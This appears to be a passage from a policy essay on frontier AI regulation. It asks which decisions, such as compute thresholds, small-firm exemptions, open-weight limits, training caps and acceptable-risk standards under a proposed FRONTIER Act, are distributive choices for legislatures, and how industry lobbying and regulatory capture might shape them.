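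Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, went further than Tucker in a 2017 exchange with him. Summers said that central bank independence might no longer be justifiable in its current form, partly because decisions about credit had brought monetary policy closer to matters that democratic institutions normally handle. Tucker would rather narrow central banks' powers and keep their independence. Both men accept that a central bank with wide powers and a vague mandate makes distributive choices.

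### Leaving redistribution to taxes

In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994), the Harvard law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that legal rules should aim at efficiency and that governments should help the poor through taxes and transfers. If they are right, a regulator can ignore distribution, and the legislature can correct the results afterwards.

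The argument is that redistributing money through legal rules costs more than doing it through income tax. Suppose a government wants to move £10 million from rich people to poor people. An income tax would discourage some high earners from working, at a cost of, say, £4 million. The government could instead change accident law so that rich people pay more than the harm they cause. People who earned more would then pay more for accidents, so the rule would discourage work about as much as the tax and also cost £4 million. It would also lead rich people to take wasteful precautions, costing perhaps another £3 million, which brings the total to £7 million, compared with £4 million for the tax.

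This argument is a strong one against choosing a bad rule on the grounds that it helps poor people. It is a much weaker objection to Majone and Tucker, who also want officials to pursue efficiency and elected politicians to handle redistribution. It does count against the view that a rule needs a legislature's approval merely because some people lose from it.

The proposal works only if the legislature makes the transfers. Tucker notes that American laws are hard to pass, so a regulator who relies on Congress to help the losers later may be counting on help that never comes. Kaplow and Shavell could answer that regulators should not try to make up for a legislature that has decided against redistribution. That answer is fair if the legislature did decide. But if a bill to help the losers died because a committee ran out of time, its failure is weak evidence of what voters wanted.

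A regulator also cannot use efficiency to choose between two equally efficient rules. Suppose it has to close one of two fishing grounds to save the fish, and closing either would save the same number at the same total cost. The crews who depend on each ground are equally poor, so an income tax would treat them alike. The legislature could create a special payment for whichever crews lost their ground, but it would then have to decide how much they deserved and who should pay. Majone and Tucker wanted elected politicians to make those decisions.

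## Which frontier AI decisions are distributive choices

A frontier AI law contains dozens of separate decisions, and the argument for having elected bodies make them is much stronger for some than for others. Setting the deadline for an incident report is mostly a practical matter, so the argument is weaker there than for deciding how many companies may train the largest models. It therefore makes more sense to apply the argument to one decision at a time than to "AI rules" as a whole.

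### Three tests

Neither Majone nor Tucker left a checklist for this, but three questions follow from their work and that of their critics:

1. Does the safety aim fix the answer within a narrow range?
2. Are the losses large, predictable and hard to compensate?
3. Is the remaining disagreement about values rather than facts?

If a lift's cable snaps at 900 kilograms, the lift cannot safely carry 1,000, whatever the tenants want. When a rule's purpose determines the answer this closely, an engineer can set the limit without favouring anybody.

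The question about losses reflects Tucker's view that only big choices need an elected body. It matters whether anyone can foresee a loss, because a legislature cannot vote on losses it doesn't know about. It also matters whether a government can make up for the loss, as it can by refunding the cost of an audit but can't when people die.

Asking whether an experiment could settle a disagreement helps separate values from facts. If two people disagree about whether a model could help someone make a virus, a good experiment might change one of their minds. But if they agree that the model adds a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic and disagree about whether faster cancer research is worth that risk, no experiment will settle their disagreement. This test reflects Tucker's condition, in The Regulatory Review, that the public broadly agree on an agency's purpose.

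An elected body has the best claim to a decision when safety considerations leave many options open, the losses are heavy, and people would still disagree if they knew all the facts. When a decision meets only some of these tests, it usually makes sense for the legislature to choose a criterion and for officials to apply it. The last column of the table is a judgement, and someone who cares more about speed than about consent could reasonably change one or two of its entries.

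| Decision | Does safety fix the answer? | Are losses large and hard to compensate? | Values or facts? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of a compute threshold | Roughly | Depends on the duties it triggers | Mostly facts | Officials, within limits set by law |
| Exemption for small firms | No | Sometimes large, but subsidies could help | Mostly values | Legislature |
| Treatment of open weights | Only for the most dangerous models | Large and widely scattered | Both | Legislature sets a criterion; officials apply it |
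| Cap on licences or total training | Perhaps the total, but not the shares | Very large | Mostly values | Legislature |
| Acceptable level of risk | No, because it defines the aim | Possibly many deaths | Mostly values | Legislature |
| Emergency order against one model | Mostly | Large for one firm, but mostly money | Mostly facts | Officials, with quick review |

### Thresholds and exemptions

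Most arguments about where to set a compute threshold concern facts, such as what models of a given size can do and how quickly algorithms improve. The European threshold is 10^25 operations and the American one is 10^26. Someone who learned that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could design a dangerous virus would want the American threshold lowered, however much they wanted to spare start-ups from regulation.

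A threshold can also move. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests that Britain could either set a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations or cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest at the time. Under the second rule, if the largest model used 10^27 operations, a developer whose model used 5 × 10^26 would have duties. Once somebody trained a model with 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and that developer would no longer have them, although its model would be no safer. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on how much hospitals, DNA suppliers and others have improved their defences in the meantime, which is again a question of fact.

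The choice of threshold matters more when it triggers heavier duties. A transparency report costs a developer little, but a company's survival might depend on getting a licence. A legislature that lets officials change the threshold should therefore set the main duties itself.

The safety aim does little to settle which smaller firms should be exempt, as the drafting history of the federal bill shows. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo audits by licensed auditors every six months. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophe in almost the same way but required licensed verifiers only for its top tier, which is limited to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

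A firm that earns $600 million and spends $2 billion on AI each year would have needed an audit by a licensed auditor twice a year under the June draft. The July bill requires one ordinary audit a year for the same firm with the same models.

Anthropic has proposed a different framework, which would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would impose duties on the firm in the example but not on the invented start-up, which never spent more than $600 million on AI in a year. The FRONTIER Act puts that start-up in its middle tier.

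The sponsors may have made the change for a factual reason, such as a fear that there would be too few licensed verifiers. But even if they could have forecast the supply perfectly, they would have had to decide how much extra risk the public should accept to help smaller developers compete. Subsidies would make this choice easier, because the government could require the audits and pay for them. Subsidies also need a legislature, since an agency usually cannot spend money that the legislature has not approved.

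### Open weights and caps

Safety concerns are almost enough to decide whether to restrict the first open-weight model that could seriously help someone start a pandemic, but they don't settle the question for most other models. Restrictions take cheap tools away from start-ups, researchers and people abroad, who are too scattered to compensate easily. Better estimates of the added danger would resolve part of the dispute, but people who accepted the same estimate could still disagree about how much the freedom to run a private copy is worth.

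A legislature could state how much added danger rules out publishing a model and whether benefits to defenders count. Officials would then test each model against that standard. But legislators might write a standard so vague that officials end up making those choices themselves.

A cap on licences or total training is the clearest distributive choice of the six. The FRONTIER Act has no such cap, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in ideas as strict as a ban on superintelligence. One incoming member of Congress has called for a pause on AI development.

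Suppose everyone agreed that a country could safely supervise 10^28 operations of frontier training a year. Six developers want 4 × 10^27 each, or 2.4 × 10^28 altogether. The government could:

- Auction the operations. The two richest developers might buy all they wanted, leaving half a share for the third and nothing for the rest.
- Divide the total equally, which gives each developer about 1.7 × 10^27.
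- Allocate shares according to past training, which would favour incumbents.
- Reserve part of the total for entrants.

All of these methods respect the safety limit. Inspectors might find three developers easier to supervise than six, which slightly favours the auction. An auction would also raise money for taxpayers, while a reserved share might later lower prices for customers. Expertise in biological weapons or computer security does not help anyone choose between those benefits.

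### When benefits must outweigh risks

Under the FRONTIER Act's definitions, risk is acceptable when a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The licensed verifier (IVO) that a very large developer hires would apply this standard. Trahan's rewrite of the bill may change the standard, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

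Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard while leaving testing methods open. The bill divides the work as Majone and Tucker recommend, with legislators choosing the goal and experts pursuing it, but the goal leaves too much undecided.

In a hypothetical country with 90 million city residents and 10 million rural ones, a new model is worth $200 a year to each city resident and $20 to each rural one. It also adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack on the old equipment in rural water systems, and such an attack would kill 10,000 people. If the government values each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, or $100 for each rural resident.

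The model passes easily because its benefits are $18.2 billion and its risk is $1 billion, but rural residents lose an average of $80 a year.

The developer could add a safeguard that blocks some useful computer-security work. The safeguard would cost each city resident $10 and remove 90% of the risk.

| | City residents | Rural residents | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | +$18.0bn | −$0.8bn | +$17.2bn |
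| With the safeguard | +$17.1bn | +$0.1bn | +$17.2bn |

Both versions pass and produce the same total. The safeguard only changes who bears the risk, so this is as purely a distributive choice as the bridge toll. Under the bill, the developer could choose the version that suits its city customers, and the IVO would have no grounds to call the safeguards inadequate. Voters have even less control over a private IVO than over a central bank, whose leaders are appointed by politicians.

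The standard also has a fault unrelated to distribution. Suppose another safeguard would cost $50 million and prevent $500 million in expected harm. Because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk, the standard, read literally, would not require the developer to add it. A better standard would require every safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. This would fix the waste but not the unfairness, because it would not require the rural safeguard, which costs exactly as much as the harm it would prevent.

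Some of the bill's definitions also favour particular groups. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, so an IVO might include the developer's profits. It weighs only catastrophic harm against those benefits, so small conveniences count in a model's favour but lost jobs don't count against it.

Property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion in a single incident. An attack that destroyed 10,000 homes worth $90,000 each without seriously hurting anyone would not count, because the damage would total $900 million, even though destroying 2,000 homes worth $600,000 each would count, at $1.2 billion.

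Compensation would also be difficult. The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophic losses, except when its wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job. But a rural family could not sue an IVO for a merely careless assessment. The family might sue the developer, but at $10 million per life, compensation for the deaths alone would come to $100 billion, more than many developers could pay.

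Nobody can estimate these probabilities as precisely as the example assumes, which is a fair reason not to put a single number in the statute and may be why the sponsors chose general words. Ritchie and colleagues propose a similarly general rule for Britain, under which companies would have to avoid imposing "intolerable risks" and an independent regulator would supervise them. Under that rule, large benefits would not justify unlimited danger, but somebody would still have to decide what risks people should tolerate.

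Congress could be more specific without knowing the odds. It could require IVOs to identify any group that bears much more risk than benefit, and forbid that result unless the developer reduces the risk or pays the group. In the example, paying each rural resident $100 a year would cost $1 billion, or about $11 per city resident. People would disagree about whether money makes such a risk acceptable, which is a good reason for elected politicians to decide whether to allow it.

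### Stopping one model

The Secretary of Commerce's decision whether to issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act is mostly about safety. If a model seems about to help someone poison a city's water, people will argue about whether the danger is real, and hardly anyone will argue that the company's sales matter more. A legislature is badly suited to judging quickly whether such a danger is real.

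Anthropic's draft bill would require the department to ask a federal judge to stop the model, according to Baker Botts. This process is slower but gives the company a hearing first. Both designs reasonably leave the decision to someone outside Congress.

An order can still involve a distributive choice, because the FRONTIER Act allows restrictions on particular people or uses. Suppose a developer can properly monitor only half of a model's current users. The Secretary could cut off everyone on the free version, everyone abroad, or new customers, and all three options might reduce the danger equally. Congress could set some priorities in advance, such as preserving hospitals' access for as long as possible.

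Fathom wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps in a company's safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. This is sensible, since an emergency order may come too late. But while almost everyone would stop a model with an even chance of causing a disaster this week, people would disagree about stopping one with a 1-in-10,000 chance over ten years. The legislature therefore needs to set a clearer standard for early intervention than for emergencies.

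### Why "redistributive" may be the wrong word

A sceptic could accept all these examples and still think "redistributive" is an exaggeration. They could argue that preventing a catastrophe benefits nearly everyone, that the costs fall on a few rich firms, and that agencies already make comparable choices about medicines, radio spectrum and nuclear power.

Many safety duties have shared benefits. Securing model weights and reporting incidents promptly help rural and city residents alike, and no group has much reason to prefer an unreported accident. Congress can safely leave most details of those duties to officials. But choosing between safeguards that protect different people, or dividing a training cap, favors some groups over others.

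Some costs of frontier AI rules fall only on rich firms. A $20 million audit of a company with $15 billion in revenue is not a serious question of social justice. But delaying or withdrawing a model also hurts its users. Ritchie and colleagues argue that competition may leave most of AI's economic value with users, so a country gains more by helping people adopt AI than by making development easy.

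Because users receive most of the value of a useful model, they would also bear most of the cost if a rule kept it off the market. If a model would create $100 billion of value a year and users would receive nine-tenths of it, a six-month delay would cost the developer $5 billion and users $45 billion. The loss would be smaller if older models could do most of the same work.

A stronger argument for leaving AI decisions to agencies is that agencies already make similar decisions in other fields. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assigns many radio frequencies. Few people would want Congress to vote on each pill or transmitter, and the same reasoning applies to individual AI models.

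The FDA also weighs benefits against risks when it reviews medicines, but the patient who might suffer a side effect is usually the person the drug might cure, and can refuse to take it. The rural residents in the example get little from the AI model and cannot refuse the risk.

In all three fields, Congress also settled some of the main questions about whom to help, though the agencies still had a lot of discretion. In 1957 it limited how much the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. In 1983 it gave companies tax credits and a period of exclusive sales for developing drugs for rare diseases. In 1993, when it authorised auctions of radio licences, it told the FCC to give small businesses and rural telephone companies a chance to take part.

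### Who pays after a terrorist attack

Terrorism insurance is a useful comparison because it also deals with rare and very expensive disasters. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government reimburses insurers for part of what they pay after a large attack (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Insurers pay no premium for this protection, but they must offer terrorism cover to businesses.

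Each insurer covers losses up to a deductible before the government pays anything. The Government Accountability Office reports that the deductible rose from 7 percent of an insurer's premiums in 2003 to 20 percent in 2020.

Suppose an insurer has $1 billion in premiums and $600 million in losses from an attack, and the government pays 80 percent of losses above the deductible. If the deductible is 7 percent of premiums, the insurer pays $176 million and the government pays $424 million. If it is 20 percent, the insurer pays $280 million and the government pays $320 million. The higher deductible shifts $104 million of the losses from taxpayers to the insurer, which may pass some of it on to customers.

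An actuary can calculate these figures but cannot show that taxpayers deserve to keep the $104 million. Congress wrote the percentages into the statute, and the Treasury runs the programme.

Expert analysis still helps. GAO found that changing the deductible would affect the government's costs less than changing the industry's aggregate retention, which is roughly the total loss that insurers and their customers must eventually cover. It also warned that some changes could make terrorism insurance scarcer or more expensive.

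| | Terrorism insurance | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the burden | Congress, by percentages | Largely developers and IVOs, under a general standard |
| Who runs the system | Treasury | Commerce Department and licensed IVOs |
| Who pays for a disaster | Insurers and government, by formula | The bill has no formula |
| When Congress must vote again | Before the programme expires, now at the end of 2027 | No expiry date |

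Congress created the insurance programme for three years and has extended it several times, so legislators have had to reconsider who pays. The transparency and audit requirements in the June draft of the federal AI bill would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, but the FRONTIER Act dropped that provision.

The insurance model has limits for AI. Legislators can divide a bill between taxpayers and insurers before anyone knows where an attack will happen, but they cannot divide deaths that way or list every town that a future AI model might endanger. Officials will therefore have to make many of these decisions, as the sceptic says, including some that hurt particular people. But Congress could still decide who should pay when a developer's money runs out, without predicting where a disaster will strike.

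## How high stakes invite capture, and of whom

Companies that might have to pay after a disaster will try to influence the decision about who pays, whether Congress or an agency makes it. Frontier AI rules could be worth billions of dollars to a few firms, so it matters which kind of body those firms would find easier to capture, meaning steer away from the public interest.

### Why a valuable rule attracts spending

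The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something an industry can buy from politicians with votes and money, since a government can keep out competitors or hold up prices. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler's conclusion that regulation generally serves the industry it covers, and combines it with Mancur Olson's 1965 explanation of why a large public rarely outbids a small industry.

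Suppose a rule would move $500 million a year from 100 million users to five AI developers. Each developer would gain $100 million and each user would lose $5. If a developer can raise the rule's chances by 20 percentage points by spending $10 million, it can expect to gain $20 million in the first year. Reading the bill would take a user more than $5 worth of time. Together, the users have as much at stake as the developers, but each would prefer that somebody else pay for a campaign against the rule.

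Industries rarely get everything they want, and Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why. In his model, a politician wants support from both producers and consumers. Suppose every extra £1 on an air fare wins him six units of support from the airlines. Passengers barely notice the first £1, which loses him one unit, but the second loses him two, the third three, and so on. He stops at £6 because a seventh £1 would lose him more support than it won, although the airlines would have liked £10.

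Higher stakes don't automatically make capture more likely. In a simple model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two rivals who would each gain $40 million from winning spend $10 million each and have an even chance. If the prize is $4 billion, they spend $1 billion each and still have an even chance. In this model, the odds depend on how unequal the two sides' stakes are. A developer with $100 million at stake wins 99 percent of the time against a consumer group that can raise money only as if it had $1 million at stake, and multiplying both stakes by ten leaves those odds unchanged.

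Higher stakes matter more when they change who takes part. A company will open a $2 million office in Washington if it has $1 billion at stake, but not if it has $1 million. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count in which the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. Members of the public who would not organise over $5 may also do so once they fear for their lives.

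### Four kinds of politics

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Each combination tends to produce a different kind of politics. The AI examples below are simplified, because most rules concentrate some costs and benefits and spread others widely.

| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
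|---|---|---|
| **A few get the benefits** | Interest-group politics: limits on open-weight models | Client politics: a licence that incumbents can easily obtain |
| **Many get the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: safety duties on the largest firms | Majoritarian politics: safety research paid for by taxpayers |

A licence fits Stigler's theory best. Incumbents gain protection from competition, while customers pay slightly more. Companies that might have entered the market don't exist yet, so they can't lobby. The licence is therefore likely to be hard for newcomers to get, for reasons unrelated to safety.

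Duties on the largest firms should produce the opposite problem. Everybody becomes a little safer, while five to ten companies pay for it and have good reason to resist. Wilson thought laws of this kind usually need a politician or campaigner who can turn public concern into votes, often after a scandal. The companies' lobbyists remain after the public loses interest, so the law may be weak, or strong but unenforced.

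Groups on both sides of the debate over restricting open-weight models have organised, because restrictions would help closed developers and hurt open ones. They may reach a compromise that suits them but leaves out researchers or small users abroad.

The winners and losers from a rule can also change over time. When a legislature introduces an expensive licence, incumbents have to pay for it and may oppose it. Ten years later they have licences and their challengers don't, so the incumbents may fight to keep the requirement. The FRONTIER Act could create another group of defenders, because the independent verification organizations (IVOs) it licenses would have a strong interest in keeping the requirement to use them, even if it turned out not to work.

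### What policy experts told researchers

Most research on capture in AI policy relies on people's reports of what they have seen. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not invite anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

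| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions politicians consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials, hold events and lobby through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts that only they have | 9 |
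| Status | Use the prestige of their executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, speaking invitations or other favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can check | 1 |

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how well it worked. The table may also have prompted some answers, and people inside the companies might have described the same meetings differently. Still, the experts had seen much of the process themselves, and much of it leaves no public record.

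Most of them worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers were not yet making money from their products, and the other said that barriers to entry mattered little compared with "billion-dollar training runs". The first reason is weaker now, since the FRONTIER Act has a tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. The second still applies to companies that are far from able to afford training a frontier model, but not to those that nearly can.

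Most interviewees also did not believe that American AI policy was already captured. They would have had trouble agreeing on a test for capture, because they named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some experts also wanted more innovation and others more power for communities.

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues, on more theoretical grounds, that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises the reasons as technical complexity, high stakes and the power of a few large firms. Metcalf worries about powerful organisations using safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, which could hurt smaller developers. Wei's interviewees worried mostly about rules that did too little. Wilson's grid suggests that each could be right about different rules.

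### How companies exert influence

Companies know much more about their own models than officials do. Wei's interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies publicised responsible uses of AI to make regulation look less necessary. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows all the statistics and can always produce more.

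Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one part of this account, the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They collected public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, kept the 2,664 most substantial, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Business comments cited less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over information.

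That is good evidence about the comments themselves, but the researchers left out reports attached to them. A company that cited nothing and attached a 300-page technical study would therefore seem to have supplied almost no evidence. The study also doesn't cover private meetings. One of Wei's interviewees said that in 2023, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

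Staff who move between government and industry take their contacts and habits of thought with them. A top aide to the Senate leader Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped the company. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but several expected more once there were rules to interpret. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few experts worked outside the industry.

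Companies can also influence a law by writing their own policy first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House the same year. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such announcements effectively set the agenda for regulation. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish safety frameworks similar to those some of them already had. This may well be sensible, since a legislature can learn from a method that works, but it also suits the developers that already had a framework.

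A company can use research funding to shape the policy debate without changing anyone's mind, by giving money, advisory board posts or time away from teaching to academics who already agree with it. These academics may be sincere, but politicians will hear their side of the argument more often. Researchers who study large models also need computing power that few universities can afford, so they may choose questions that interest whoever provides it.

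Campaign money can influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewee said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a politician drops a bill after such a warning, there is no donation to trace.

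### When influence counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard of proof for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and then show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Bakers' support for a hygiene law that prevents food poisoning does not prove capture, even if the law also closes a few dirty competing bakeries.

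Capture can weaken rules as well as tighten them. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for industry pressure that weakens regulation, either by removing duties or by undermining enforcement. Carelessness can weaken rules too. One of Wei's interviewees recalled that officials let Facebook's racially targeted housing advertisements break old laws for years, partly because they did not understand what was happening. Unless the company's actions helped cause that lapse, it would be a failure of government but not capture.

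News coverage contains many possible examples of capture. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances in 100 articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The paper calls the problem an emergency, but also says that it did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Its categories include disputed readings of copyright and privacy law, so an instance may be a company defending itself in court. Wei and colleagues point out that firms also accuse each other of capture when it suits them.

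**The EU AI Act.** Wei's interviewees said that companies tried to widen the exemption for open models and raise the compute threshold. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose systems such as its own as high risk by default. These efforts aimed at lighter duties. But the final Act still applies its safety duties to open models with systemic risk, and its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. The companies therefore got only part of what they wanted. That part, the exemption for less powerful open models, has a respectable public-interest case.

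Birhane and colleagues make a stronger complaint about the Act's code of practice. They say that industry took part in the drafting and that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. This is what one would expect from capture, but meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard would still require showing that the drafters made those changes because of the companies and not, for example, because they thought other laws already protected those rights.

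According to amuse, the Washington Examiner reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier, which has the heaviest duties, so the bill is an odd choice for a company that only wants to burden its rivals. Between June and July, the sponsors had also limited the licensed checks to that tier, which helps smaller competitors.

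OpenAI could still gain from the bill in other ways. As introduced, it would displace several state laws, and it relies on private verifiers, whereas Representative Gottheimer would use government reviewers. But politicians have not simply followed the company's wishes. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would keep stricter state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Fathom, which promotes the verification model, says the sponsors improved their draft on advice from across the field. Those changes could reflect healthy consultation or successful lobbying, and we could tell which only by comparing who asked for each change.

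Birhane and colleagues cite a political committee, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that has tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. If the committee wanted a Congress that would leave AI companies alone, the November 2026 elections seem to have gone badly for it. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and incoming congressional committee chairs have promised investigations. The money may still have decided particular races, and a member who won with the industry's help may be useful to it later on a bill that few voters notice.

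Nvidia's chip licences come closest to meeting the standard. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months and built a close relationship with President Trump before the administration agreed to license H200 chips for China. The *New York Times* later found that the approved firms included some with ties to suppliers of China's military, according to Lau and colleagues. The export controls exist largely to keep advanced chips from that military, so the decision appears to depart from their purpose and favour a company that had lobbied for it.

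Defenders of the sales could answer that China has less reason to build its own chips if it depends on American ones. That is a legitimate public-interest argument, and the Commerce Department may have believed it. The department's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and a major Nvidia customer, is harder to judge. Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies.

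### Interests outside the AI industry

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that advanced AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, so they, as well as AI companies, might try to steer a central regulator. For example, a medical association could persuade the regulator to let only doctors use a diagnostic model that works safely without them. This is not strictly regulatory capture, since doctors are not the regulated industry here, but patients would suffer in much the same way. A law confined to catastrophic risk makes such lobbying harder, because it is difficult to argue that a cheap diagnosis poses that kind of risk.

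R Street applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI regulation. The theory is named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because they could sell illegal drink while the shops were closed. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and their sincere arguments help companies that want protection from competitors.

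The theory explains how a selfish campaign can borrow respectable arguments, but it does not show that the arguments are wrong. The theory also applies to the other side. Many researchers sincerely believe open models benefit science, and their arguments help Nvidia sell chips.

Companies can influence foreign governments too. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The companies brought well-paid jobs, which encouraged Ireland to keep pleasing them while other EU countries bore some of the cost. A country with cheap electricity could make a similar offer to AI developers, and its voters might be happy with the result.

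### A model in which politicians are easier to capture

In a draft of July 2003, Alesina and Tabellini came close to concluding that the danger of capture is a reason to give big choices to unelected officials. In their model, a policymaker divides limited effort between two tasks. One benefits voters in general, while the other benefits only a small organised group, such as an industry. The more effort he puts into helping the group, the less he has left for the voters.

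Each unit of effort on the voters' task is worth 1 to the voters. A unit spent on the group's task is worth 1 + *γ* to the group, so a high *γ* (gamma) means that the group has a great deal at stake. The group can offer either a politician or a bureaucrat an illegal bribe, but only the politician can accept legal campaign contributions. These pay for advertising and other help that makes voters easier to satisfy. If *h* is the amount by which the first unit of contributions lowers the performance voters demand, the group gives nothing when

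*h* < 1 ÷ (1 + *γ*)

The more an industry has at stake (*γ*), the less effective campaign money (*h*) has to be before it is worth spending. If *γ* is 1, contributions are not worth making unless *h* is above a half. If *γ* is 9, they may be worth making once *h* is above a tenth. If contributions stay effective enough even after the industry has given a lot, the politician devotes all his effort to the industry, and voters get only what his natural ability produces without effort.

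A bureaucrat has no campaign to fund, so an interest group has to bribe him and compensate him for the risk of a fine. Where courts work well, the bribe may cost the group more than it is worth. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that policies may be safer with bureaucrats when small, powerful interests have very large stakes. They suggest this is one reason bureaucrats regulate electricity and water companies in many rich countries.

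High stakes also make bribery more tempting. If an official has a 10 percent chance of being caught and would then pay a $5 million fine, his expected penalty is $500,000. A company with $1 billion at stake could easily cover that. The bureaucrat's advantage therefore depends on punishments that money cannot compensate for, such as prison, or on officials who would refuse any bribe.

### Jobs, knowledge and elected regulators

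The weakest assumption in the model is that an industry can influence a bureaucrat only by breaking the law. Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat wants to impress future employers, and in AI those might be the companies he regulates. Suppose he gets a reward of 1 from everyone else for each unit of effort on the voters' task, and 1.1 from AI companies for each unit on theirs. In the model, effort is equally tiring on either task, so he would work only on the companies' task, even without a bribe.

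Real officials respond less mechanically than this. A company may also prefer to hire the official who found its mistakes, since she has shown she is good at the job. In that case, the hope of a private career encourages strict enforcement. We do not know which effect is stronger in AI, because the United States has never had an agency dedicated to frontier models.

The model also assumes that the policymaker knows which actions serve the voters. A regulator who depends on developers for test results may favour those developers by mistake. Politicians depend on the same companies for information and usually have fewer specialists to question it, so this problem weakens the case for bureaucrats without clearly strengthening the case for politicians.

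Some American states elect their electricity regulators, while others appoint them. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that elected regulators tend to keep prices lower. Alesina and Tabellini cite this as evidence against their own conclusion, though they also suggest that low prices may reduce investment, leaving customers with worse power lines later.

Besley and Coate's explanation is that a separate election lets people vote on electricity alone. In an election for governor, voters also weigh schools, taxes and crime, so a governor can appoint an industry-friendly regulator and lose few votes over it. This does little to support the case for Congress, whose members also stand for election on dozens of issues at once. It is better evidence for electing an AI regulator directly, which none of the main federal proposals would do.

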